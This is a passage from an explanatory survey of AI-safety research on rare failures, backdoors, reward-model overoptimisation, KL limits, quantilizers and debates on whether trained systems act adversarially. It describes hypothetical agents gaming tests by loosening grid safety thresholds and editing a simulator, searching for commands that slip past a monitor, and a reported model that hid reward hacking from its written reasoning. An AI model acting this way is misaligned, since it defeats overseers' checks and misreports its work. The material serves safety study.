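If the deployed model has a 2% chance of ever reading the factors, and a 90% chance of misbehaving if it does, the estimated risk is 1.8%. Training can act on that figure without anyone having factored the number. A description that fits only absurd situations gets a low weight, so this method avoids treating every possible failure as a likely one. (The approximation is exact only if a single description picks out all the failing inputs and no others. If a model has several unrelated triggers, it understates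 the risk.)

The 90% is the hard part because no one can run the model on inputs that no one can write. The overseer has to work out the answer by examining the model's internals. Hubinger concludes that the proposal should mostly work if developers can make models transparent enough, and otherwise has little chance. The proposal was theoretical, and Hubinger did not test it on a trained model.

### Searching inside the model

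A more practical method changes the model's internal state directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, let the attacker alter a network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Call the layers before the attack f and the layers after it g. Training then looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even under the worst internal change δ:

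$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The tester hopes that some internal change will put the network into the state a trigger would have caused, even if the tester doesn't know the trigger. In the RSA case, the attack might switch on whatever activations represent the presence of the factors. A model that spread this signal over many activations, or disguised it, might not respond to a small change.

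Casper and colleagues also use a perturbation budget ε, but they write that the threat they consider is "*not* an attacker that has access to the latent space". Their budget is a training setting, not a claim about what real attackers do, so the objection that no real attacker would respect it does not apply.

The budget ε still needs an interpretation. Many internal states don't correspond to any possible input, so a large budget trains the model against situations it can never be in, while a small one may not reach the state that matters. Casper and colleagues kept each altered activation within the range seen in the current batch of examples, but still found the size of the budget hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

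They tested the method by planting trojans, which are hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong response, and training the models further on data without the triggers. For an image classifier, they measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary pictures and robustness. Training against attacks on activations improved this trade-off by 68% more than training against attacks on pixels, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for trojans triggered by a patch in the picture. For trojans triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. Training against small pixel changes often made the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks. This is further evidence that robustness inside a norm ball may not carry over to other inputs.

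The results for language models were less encouraging. On a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model, latent training removed the same trojans better than the alternative with one dataset and worse with another. Every method the researchers tried entrenched the trojans more deeply in some runs. The researchers could see this because they knew the triggers. A developer who didn't know them would have had no direct way to tell whether the training had helped.

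### Estimating rare failures without an attacker

Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate directly how often a model fails, even when failures are too rare to appear in ordinary testing. A model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test question. This estimate can be informative even if every answer they saw was harmless. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions.

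Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest chance of a harmful answer among a set of questions roughly follows a power law in the number of questions. For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 questions has a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer, but they assume that questions in use come from the same distribution as the test questions and that attackers don't adapt.

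Estimating the probability of a harmful answer to even a single question can take thousands of tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, 313 harmful questions. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

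They altered the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sampled from that, and corrected for the difference. If the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's chance of a harmful answer is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Like an attack, it searches for failures, but it also accounts for how unlikely each one is in the original model.

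These probabilities can change greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to make the rewordings adversarial. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings is a very weak search, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence about what a determined user could get. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) similarly argues that when two models refuse the same request, one may still give much more total probability to harmful continuations than the other, which leaves more for an attacker to find.

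Even rarer failures are harder to estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search over input texts often found no triggering text and returned an estimate of zero, which is falsely reassuring in the same way as a weak attack that fails. Parulekar and Liu searched over activations instead and broke the event into stages. If one in ten cases at each stage reaches the next, nine stages give a probability of one in a billion, and no single stage is hard to sample. They tested this only on very small models with one, two or four layers, and the failure they measured was the model's top choice being a particular token. A rival method that tends to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as an auditor worried about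 catastrophe might.

All of these estimates depend on an assumed distribution of inputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used another language model to construct one. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, responded in ways that consumed excessive resources. Because every model is tested on the same distribution, the figures are useful for comparing models, but they are not failure rates in real use. If a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, any distribution that a tester could write today would give those factors almost no chance of appearing, so the estimated risk would be close to zero until someone published them.

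## What limits a misaligned system's search if no perturbation budget does

A tester who estimates a failure rate has to assume some distribution of inputs. An AI system that chooses its own actions doesn't have to follow that distribution, or start from a natural example and alter it slightly. The usual reply to the 2018 critique is therefore that if small perturbation budgets are unrealistic for spammers, they are even less realistic for a capable misaligned system, so the critique either leaves the worst-case argument intact or makes the worst case worse. The reply is right about the budget, but people who use it often also conclude that the system has no limits at all, which doesn't follow.

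### Plans that resemble nothing natural

Researchers introduced the norm ball so that a perturbed picture could be assumed to keep the original's label. A planning agent doesn't need labels to carry over, because it compares plans by their scores. The plan with the best score may be unlike anything a person has ever done.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing. These changes reduce recorded outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A company that had checked its reward function only on slightly altered versions of its engineers'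 past work would probably have missed this plan.

The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them. Marklund and colleagues grant that designers can usually patch any particular failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information a safe proxy must contain, which is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the proxy has to cover. If the agent could reach any given outcome in only one environment in a million, the proxy would have to cover about a million outcomes, because the designer doesn't know beforehand which will be reachable. In this model, a limit on what the agent can reach doesn't help a designer who doesn't know what the limit is.

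The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome is no guide to the value of another, which is too pessimistic, since people who object to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the number to cover could remain just as large. But that argument assumes an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. If a group contained many harmless outcomes and the agent could nearly always reach at least one, the designer's task would be much smaller.

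### Limits that nobody has to impose

The agent in that model knows its environment completely and picks the best possible policy. Real systems have limited knowledge, computing power, time and available actions.

The agent that maintains a company's servers can't delete the backups without the password to the backup system, however highly it rates that plan. If one command in 10²⁰ would get a harmful action past the monitor, and the agent could try a million commands a second on a private copy of the monitor, random trials would take about three million years on average to find one. Without the copy, the agent would risk being shut down at its first failure, and the operators might replace the monitor before the search succeeded.

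None of these limits requires an action to resemble a natural one, so they are not perturbation budgets. They are also less dependable than a norm ball, which stays the same size however capable the attacker is. If the agent can compute the monitor's gradient, three million years might shrink to seconds. If it can write and run programs, one ordinary-looking command may start a much larger search than the agent could carry out itself. Anyone who argues from the absence of a budget therefore still has to say what the system can do, know and compute. (Whether it would be inclined to search is a separate matter.)

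### Choosing at random from the best actions

Designers can also limit a search deliberately. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one method, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program that is told to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would take whichever action scored best. A quantilizer instead starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

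Since the quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, P(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) any harm that the score leaves out, which can be zero but not negative. Then

$$P(a)\le \frac{p(a)}{q}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

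If human traders would cause a crash with one trade in ten million, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 would cause one with at most one trade in 10,000. Its designers don't need to know which trades cause crashes.

The forum comment *explained simply quantilizers* singles out a theorem of Taylor's as the important part of the work. According to the theorem, designers can't do better than a quantilizer if they know only that average harm under the trusted distribution is below some level. All the harm might come from a single action, so a method that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under that distribution could exceed the limit on expected harm. This is also worst-case reasoning, but it covers every possible pattern of harm and results in a design that can be useful.

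The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. If one trade in 1,000 in that distribution would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 might choose only those trades. The cap also limits good actions, so if people would make a brilliant trade once in a trillion times, the quantilizer would make it at most once in a billion.

### Two searches with the same KL divergence

A language model can do something very similar by drawing n responses and keeping the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact probability that it returns a response y, assuming that no two responses have the same score:

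$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

Here F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The difference between them is the original probability of y, so best-of-n can make no response more than n times as likely. Only responses very near the top become almost n times as likely. With n = 1,000, a rare response at the 99th percentile becomes about 0.04 times as likely as before, because the draws nearly always include a higher-scoring response.

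The KL divergence of a policy π from its starting point, the base policy π₀, is

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

KL divergence takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become and averages it over the new policy's responses. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier papers had often given as the exact value. If a model has just two equally likely responses, for instance, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n is.

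For n = 1,000 the bound is 5.9 nats. Suppose that a disastrous response has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base policy. Best-of-1,000 can raise that to at most one in a million, even if the scorer likes the disaster better than anything else. Now take another policy with the same KL divergence, which gives the disastrous response with probability a and otherwise behaves just like the base policy. Solving

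$$a\ln\frac{a}{10^{-9}}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-10^{-9}}=5.909$$

gives a ≈ 0.315.

| Search | KL divergence from the base policy | Highest chance of the disastrous response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in a billion |
| Quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 | 6.9 nats | 1 in a million |
| Best of 1,000 | At most 5.9 nats | 1 in a million |
| Any policy within 5.9 nats | At most 5.9 nats | About 31.5% |

The quantilizer has a larger KL divergence than the policy in the last row but is about 315,000 times safer on this measure. So the size of a limit tells us little unless we know what kind of limit it is, as with the norms for images. Best-of-n and quantilizers limit how much more likely each response can become, whereas a limit on KL divergence applies to an average, so a search can use all of it to make one response much more likely.

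Whether a KL penalty limits how much more likely a response can become depends on the range of scores. Reinforcement learning of language models commonly maximises the score r minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β sets the penalty's strength. The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1, no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely, which is about 22,000 times for β = 0.1 and 485 million times for β = 0.05. If scores have no upper limit, the increase has no upper limit either.

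### How optimisation wore out reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a search moves further from its base policy. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its comparisons of pairs of responses to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

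The proxy's score went on rising, whereas the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

In these formulas, α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and this β is not the penalty strength above. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at 6.25 nats and return to its starting value at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies were more robust to optimization, as were proxies trained on more comparisons, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

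These results support both the proxy argument and the case for limits. An ordinary search with no perturbation budget found the proxy's errors, but a search that stopped early enough gave better responses than no search. The harm was also mild, since the responses only got lower scores from the gold model.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty was less useful than its popularity suggests. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping training sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation. They note that a very small, well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

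The experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues did not expect these models to be able to deliberately manipulate a proxy, and warned that the trends might not hold for models that could. Their gold model stood in for human judges, so the results do not measure any gap between what judges approve of and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that direct alignment algorithms also over-optimise, even though they train a language model on human preferences without building a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic.

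Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how a proxy's training data affects the safe amount of optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. Suppose that the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the training data and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in quality can't exceed

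$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

For 5.9 nats and unlimited data, that ceiling is 3.4 standard deviations. Best-of-1,000 sampling with a perfect scorer reaches about 3.2. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, more optimisation can't raise the ceiling and may begin to exploit the proxy's errors. The useful budget therefore grows slowly with data. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 nats, and raising it by ten nats takes about 22,000 times as many.

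Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This is good evidence about ordinary over-optimisation, but the bell curve and the gold model leave out rare, enormous errors.

### Errors that are rare and enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied those errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy's score as U = V + X, where V is the real value of a response and X is the error, and ask how quickly the chance of an error above t shrinks as t grows. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, it shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential function of t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme errors are more common than under a bell curve.

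Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, a heavy-tailed distribution. An error above 1,000 then has a one-in-a-billion chance. A policy that raises this chance to one in 1,000 and otherwise behaves like the base policy gains at least one point of average score, since a thousandth of its responses score more than 1,000 points too high. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.013 nats. Larger errors allow a larger gain with less divergence. An error above a million has a chance of 10⁻¹⁸, and raising that to one in 100,000 gains at least ten points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

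The same trick fails when the tail is light. If the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, the first version requires about 1 nat and the second about 10.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy scores with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, while their real value stays about the same as the base policy's. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of real value, relaxing the KL penalty raises real value without limit, provided that real value is also light-tailed and has no upper bound.

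"Catastrophic" here means that a huge proxy score brings no real improvement. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophic performance more strictly, excluding small harms such as a robot knocking over a vase. A policy that matches the base policy on average need not be catastrophic by their definition. But the theorem shows that a small KL divergence doesn't keep a search away from the proxy's worst errors. If the response with the enormous error were also a disaster, the first policy above would produce it a thousand times as often as best-of-1,000 could.

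Existing reward models don't seem to have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used two open models, one small and one medium-sized, to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. Most sets of scores looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also attacked the medium-sized model with a gradient-guided search for high-scoring text. The best text it found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain less than 0.03 points on average. A stronger search might have done better, because no one can check all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

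This finding doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues' models still over-optimised. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and real value aren't independent, because whatever produces a large error also tends to make a response bad. If so, light tails would not be enough protection.

A designer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the score. That works for a video game but could be a mistake for a stock-trading program, because financial returns are heavy-tailed and a program with capped rewards would be penalized equally for all losses past the cap, however large. Kwa and colleagues also don't claim that training must end in the heavy-tailed failure. The policies in their theorem are one family among many high-scoring ones, and which of them training finds depends on how the training proceeds.

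### Long sequences of actions

Most of these results concern a single response, whereas an agent takes thousands of steps. Suppose that at each step the server agent chooses between two commands that the trusted distribution makes equally likely, and that one particular sequence of 40 commands disables the backups. Sampling from the trusted distribution would produce that sequence about once in a trillion runs. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 at every step at most doubles each command's probability. But if the wrong command scores higher every time, the quantilizer will choose all 40 with certainty, because 40 doublings multiply the sequence's probability by about 1.1 trillion.

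Applying the quantilizer to whole plans would keep the factor at 2, but it would require ranking them, and most depend on events that haven't happened yet. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time. It assumes that harms at different steps are independent, which isn't true of the 40 commands because each is harmless alone.

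KL divergence also accumulates over tokens, so a drift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2.6 nats over 256 tokens and 10,000 nats over a million. Turning a one-in-a-billion outcome into a certainty takes only 20.7 nats.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that even a strict limit on an agent's total divergence from its base policy may fail. For a language model, the base policy is a network that imitates human text, not a human. A careful imitator can't rule out that people would behave differently in a situation it has never seen, so it must give some probability to the rule "act as people do until event E happens, then do whatever maximises the reward". If the extra part of that rule takes 20 bits to write down, an ideal imitator gives it a weight of at least about 2⁻²⁰ compared with the plain rule. After E, the agent can then switch to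 maximising reward, which adds about 14 nats to the total divergence however long the agent continues.

A real rule would take more than 20 bits, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits doesn't grow with the length of the episode. It depends on how simple the goal and the event are to describe. More training data makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, which raises the safe KL limit, but extremely slowly. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run, so its relevance to real models is an empirical question.

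To investigate this, they trained a language model to play a teacher in written conversations with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the base policy. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which gave half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher used much of it early to switch to a simple strategy of saying nothing, and the student fell silent too. Staying silent after that used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently.

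GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. In longer conversations, the KL divergence per token was lower, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the smaller budget and rose for the larger one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total KL divergence. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it leads to catastrophe, because the teacher was unhelpful rather than dangerous and empty replies were easy for the base model to produce.

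As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that considers every plausible account of how its human demonstrators behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these accounts gives it. Where the accounts disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks for help. With high probability, limiting a system's distance from this imitator also limits its distance from the demonstrators. No one knew how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour could hold back superhuman performance.

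### Training for things the base policy would not do

That drawback matters most in large-scale reinforcement learning, where developers want abilities that the base policy lacks. Suppose a model would describe a working cure for some disease once in 10³⁰ attempts. Best-of-n would need about 10³⁰ samples to find it. A KL budget of 69 nats would be enough to make the cure certain, or any disaster with the same starting probability. A limit defined only by distance from the base policy allows both or neither, so the score has to rank the cure above the disaster.

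Marklund and colleagues prove that even when the designer can supply only a little information about what people want, there is some proxy and some strength of KL penalty for which a search does better than an uninformed policy. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. It is encouraging, but it doesn't specify what strength developers should use. Marklund and colleagues write that, in practice, developers limit a search by keeping the policy close to its base or by stopping training early, and that both reduce what the system can achieve.

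Developers can detect some failures by monitoring KL divergence during training. It rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed into empty openers in 2025. The same check would not have detected Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher, because it stayed within its budget throughout.

A limit that holds in training may also hold less well in use, because developers measure KL divergence as an average over training prompts. An average of 5.9 nats can come from a policy that barely moves on 999 prompts in 1,000 and moves by 5,900 nats on the other one. If an agent meets prompts like that one more often in use, the average will be much higher, even though the model hasn't changed.

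Even the stricter kind of limit applies to each response separately, and rare failures add up over many uses. If a service returns a million independent responses a day, keeping the chance of any disastrous response below 1% over a year requires each response to have less than about a one in 36 billion chance of being disastrous. In the example above, best-of-1,000 allowed a chance of one in a million.

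## Whether a trained system would search for failures at all

Limits on how a system can search for failures matter only if it searches for them. Gilmer and colleagues asked security researchers to name a real attacker with a reason to attack. Barnett and colleagues apply much the same test to arguments about AI. A system with no perturbation budget might never look for a disastrous plan, even if it could find one in seconds.

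### Pope's case that training is not an adversary

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued on a podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. He recommended the attitude of computer security, where designers assume that somebody will find and use any flaw they leave. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk at about 5%, replied that this attitude does not suit training an AI to have good values, because nothing in the training process is trying to defeat the people who run it.

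A security filter that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the attacks that get through. Gradient descent isn't an adversary searching for ways around the training method, so a method that produces acceptable values 99% of the time will keep doing so. Pope called such a method very close to a full solution.

That is fair for a single training run, but over many runs the remaining 1% adds up. If 50 separately trained systems each have an independent 1% chance of turning out misaligned, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Selection can also work against developers without anyone intending it. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 5 yield an aligned system, 90 yield a misaligned system that fails a safety test, and 5 yield a misaligned system that passes. The test catches about 95% of the misaligned systems, yet a developer who retrains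 until something passes will end up with a misaligned system half the time. (Without the test it would be 95% of the time, so the test is still worth having.)

Pope accepted that deployed models face hostile people. In early 2023, ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI intended in most ordinary conversations, but a clever user could quickly make it fail. The user searched for wording that would get ChatGPT to break its own rules, and ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards such wording.

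Pope also argued that good values don't require immunity to every input. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, but that doesn't mean everyone has bad values. Pope judged values by whether a person or an AI moves towards such situations or away from them. People try to avoid torture, and an AI that knew it could be fooled might take precautions too. Pope expected a preference for avoiding these situations to be far easier to train than perfect robustness.

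Pope conceded that a bad enough failure of training would itself create an adversary, the misaligned AI. But that AI doesn't exist while developers are deciding how to train it, so it can't interfere with their choice. He wanted developers to focus on never creating it, because he doubted that any method could hold against every level of hostile intelligence.

One reader replied that AI is meant to be intelligent, so the adversary may be inside the system. Pope answered that the mathematics of training doesn't "think back", although a misaligned AI would. The reader agreed, but described training as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the data. If most high-scoring programs are misaligned, a neutral search will usually return a misaligned one. Developers would then need to be suspicious when choosing what to reward, even before any opponent exists.

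They still disagreed about how many choices of reward and data lead to aligned systems. Pope cited an experiment in which a language model trained on more text became less likely to learn shortcuts from a small later dataset. This is encouraging, but the experiment tested linguistic rules, so it is weak evidence about goals. Another reader asked what would happen if someone deliberately rewarded harmful behaviour, a case Pope's argument doesn't cover.

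Pope's objection therefore applies to how a system is made. The safeguard argument starts from a system that is already misaligned, and the objection gives no reason to expect such a system to leave its safeguards alone.

### Turner's two children

In essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, the alignment researcher Alex Turner asked what a trained agent would search for. Many alignment proposals combine an actor, which proposes plans, with a grader, which scores them. Because the grader is a proxy, an actor whose only goal is a high score has a reason to look for plans that fool it. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter.

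He illustrated the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about how she rates his plans, or she could make him care about working hard. At first, the boy would study in either case. But as the boy who cares about her ratings gets smarter, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously favours plans that involve the gym, so he spends more time there. Later he finds that writing certain symbols on a blackboard would raise her rating from 8 or 9 to 10 million. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to write the symbols, because they wouldn't help him do that.

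The same contrast applies to the program that a hospital asks to cut its waiting times. Recording patients late works well if the program's goal is a lower recorded figure, but if its goal is for patients to wait less, it will reject that plan because it doesn't shorten their wait.

Turner doesn't claim that the second kind of agent never makes mistakes. Anyone who picks the best-looking of several options tends to pick one they have overrated. Suppose that the real values of the options and the errors in judging them follow independent bell curves with the same standard deviation. If m is the average maximum of n draws from the standard bell curve, the winner's average overestimate, in those standard deviations, is

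$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For three options this is about 0.6, and for a million it is about 3.4. The winner's real value rises by the same amount, because these errors are light-tailed. Turner says that people choosing between three research projects don't expect a fatal error, whereas an agent that searches every possible plan for the highest score finds its grader's worst errors. An agent that cares about the result can decide where to search and avoid plans likely to mislead it.

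On this account, a value influences decisions in certain situations and can have gaps. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this and starts out elsewhere, he will stay away from the house. Turner also supposes that a harmful impulse controlled him whenever he saw a particular QR code, and expects that his life would probably turn out much the same. These examples directly challenge any objective that judges a system by its worst response to any possible observation. The challenge works only if the bad situation is rare and nobody else brings it about, or if the agent knows of the weakness and wants to avoid it.

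In a related essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He is describing how a trained agent chooses its plans. He does not object to developers scoring an agent during training.

### How readers answered Turner

Rohin Shah, the author of the Alignment Newsletter, asked how the mother would get the second child. She might instead raise a child who values hard challenges and signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Similarly, a developer training an AI to make diamonds might mistakenly reward it for showing the camera a picture of diamonds. The AI could then come to value pictures and pursue them with all its ability, without wanting to fool anyone.

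Turner replied that arguments linking imperfection to disaster mostly apply to graders. In Turner's example, a person who lost one of the many impulses that make up a love of sweets would still love sweets. Shah answered that he was worried about a system learning the wrong value, not about it losing part of the right one. Another commenter imagined an agent that, because of an error in training, values invented objects called "Liemonds" as well as diamonds. The agent could fill the universe with Liemonds without deceiving itself.

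Shah also doubted that the two kinds of agent differ as much as Turner claimed. An AI that values diamonds might find a cheaper process that leaves impurities, and would then have to decide whether the product still counted as diamond, so its search for efficiency would strain its own concept of a diamond. A grader only has to withstand the plans that its particular actor can find, not every conceivable plan. The grader could also inspect the reasoning behind a plan.

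Turner seems right that having a goal differs from trying to fool the measure of that goal, and that the proxy argument often confuses the two. But his conclusion depends on training having instilled roughly the right values. If it hasn't, the agent may still work against the people who try to stop it, even if it never tries to fool its own evaluator.

### When a main system has reason to exploit a helper

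*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, by Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from the helper models that developers use to train or check it. Gleave and colleagues used their own judgement to rate five approaches by the main system's ability to exploit its helper and its incentive to do so. They treat this incentive as varying with the training method.

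| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that supplies the training score | Medium | High | High |
| AI that helps people judge the main system's work | Medium | High | High |
| Model used in training the main system to imitate demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitator of people that the main system builds on by consulting copies | High | Low | Medium |
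| Tool that audits the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In the first two rows, fooling the helper raises the score that training maximises. The main system doesn't need to know that a helper exists, because the adversary may be gradient descent, which the paper calls "a relatively stupid optimization process". In the fourth row, the imitator answers hard questions by asking copies of itself simpler ones. It knows a lot about its own weaknesses but has a reason to avoid questions that would make a copy fail, just as Turner's reflective agent avoids misleading plans.

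An auditing tool gives no training score, so the main system gains nothing directly by fooling it. But if developers abandon a run or change its settings whenever the tool reports a problem, they select for systems that pass the audit. A system that understood its situation and had long-term aims might also try to pass on purpose. This would be difficult, since the system might not know which tests to expect and couldn't practise on them.

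One commenter disputed the first row, arguing that developers keep the trained policy and can discard the reward model, so the reward model only has to be accurate about the policy's current outputs. When those outputs exploit an error in the reward model, people see the odd responses, label them as bad and update the reward model. A weak reward model then requires extra labels, and the commenter expected larger models to need fewer.

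One author agreed that only the final policy matters, but thought the number of labels needed could be enormous. Suppose that a reward model has 1,000 distinct errors. Ten rounds of correction leave about one error if each round removes half of those remaining, but removing them all takes 1,000 rounds if each round removes only the error people have just seen. The author expected the problem to become serious when developers want systems with abilities beyond any person's, because that takes far more training than people can label.

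They also disagreed about the harm. The commenter expected exploited reward models to produce a useless policy, which companies would notice early and have strong commercial reasons to fix. The author worried that occasionally rewarding bad behaviour could build up a part of the policy that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide rather than remove it. Zhao's collapsed policy fits the commenter's account because it was useless and easy to spot.

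### Learning to leave shortcuts unmentioned

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) gives some support to the author's worry. In one training run, Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The model openly discussed such shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

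A model can produce this result without wanting to deceive anyone. If training penalises a model for writing about a shortcut but still rewards the shortcut, the highest-scoring behaviour is to take the shortcut and not mention it. Gradient descent can find that behaviour as it finds any other. But the outcome resembles concealment, and an overseer who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

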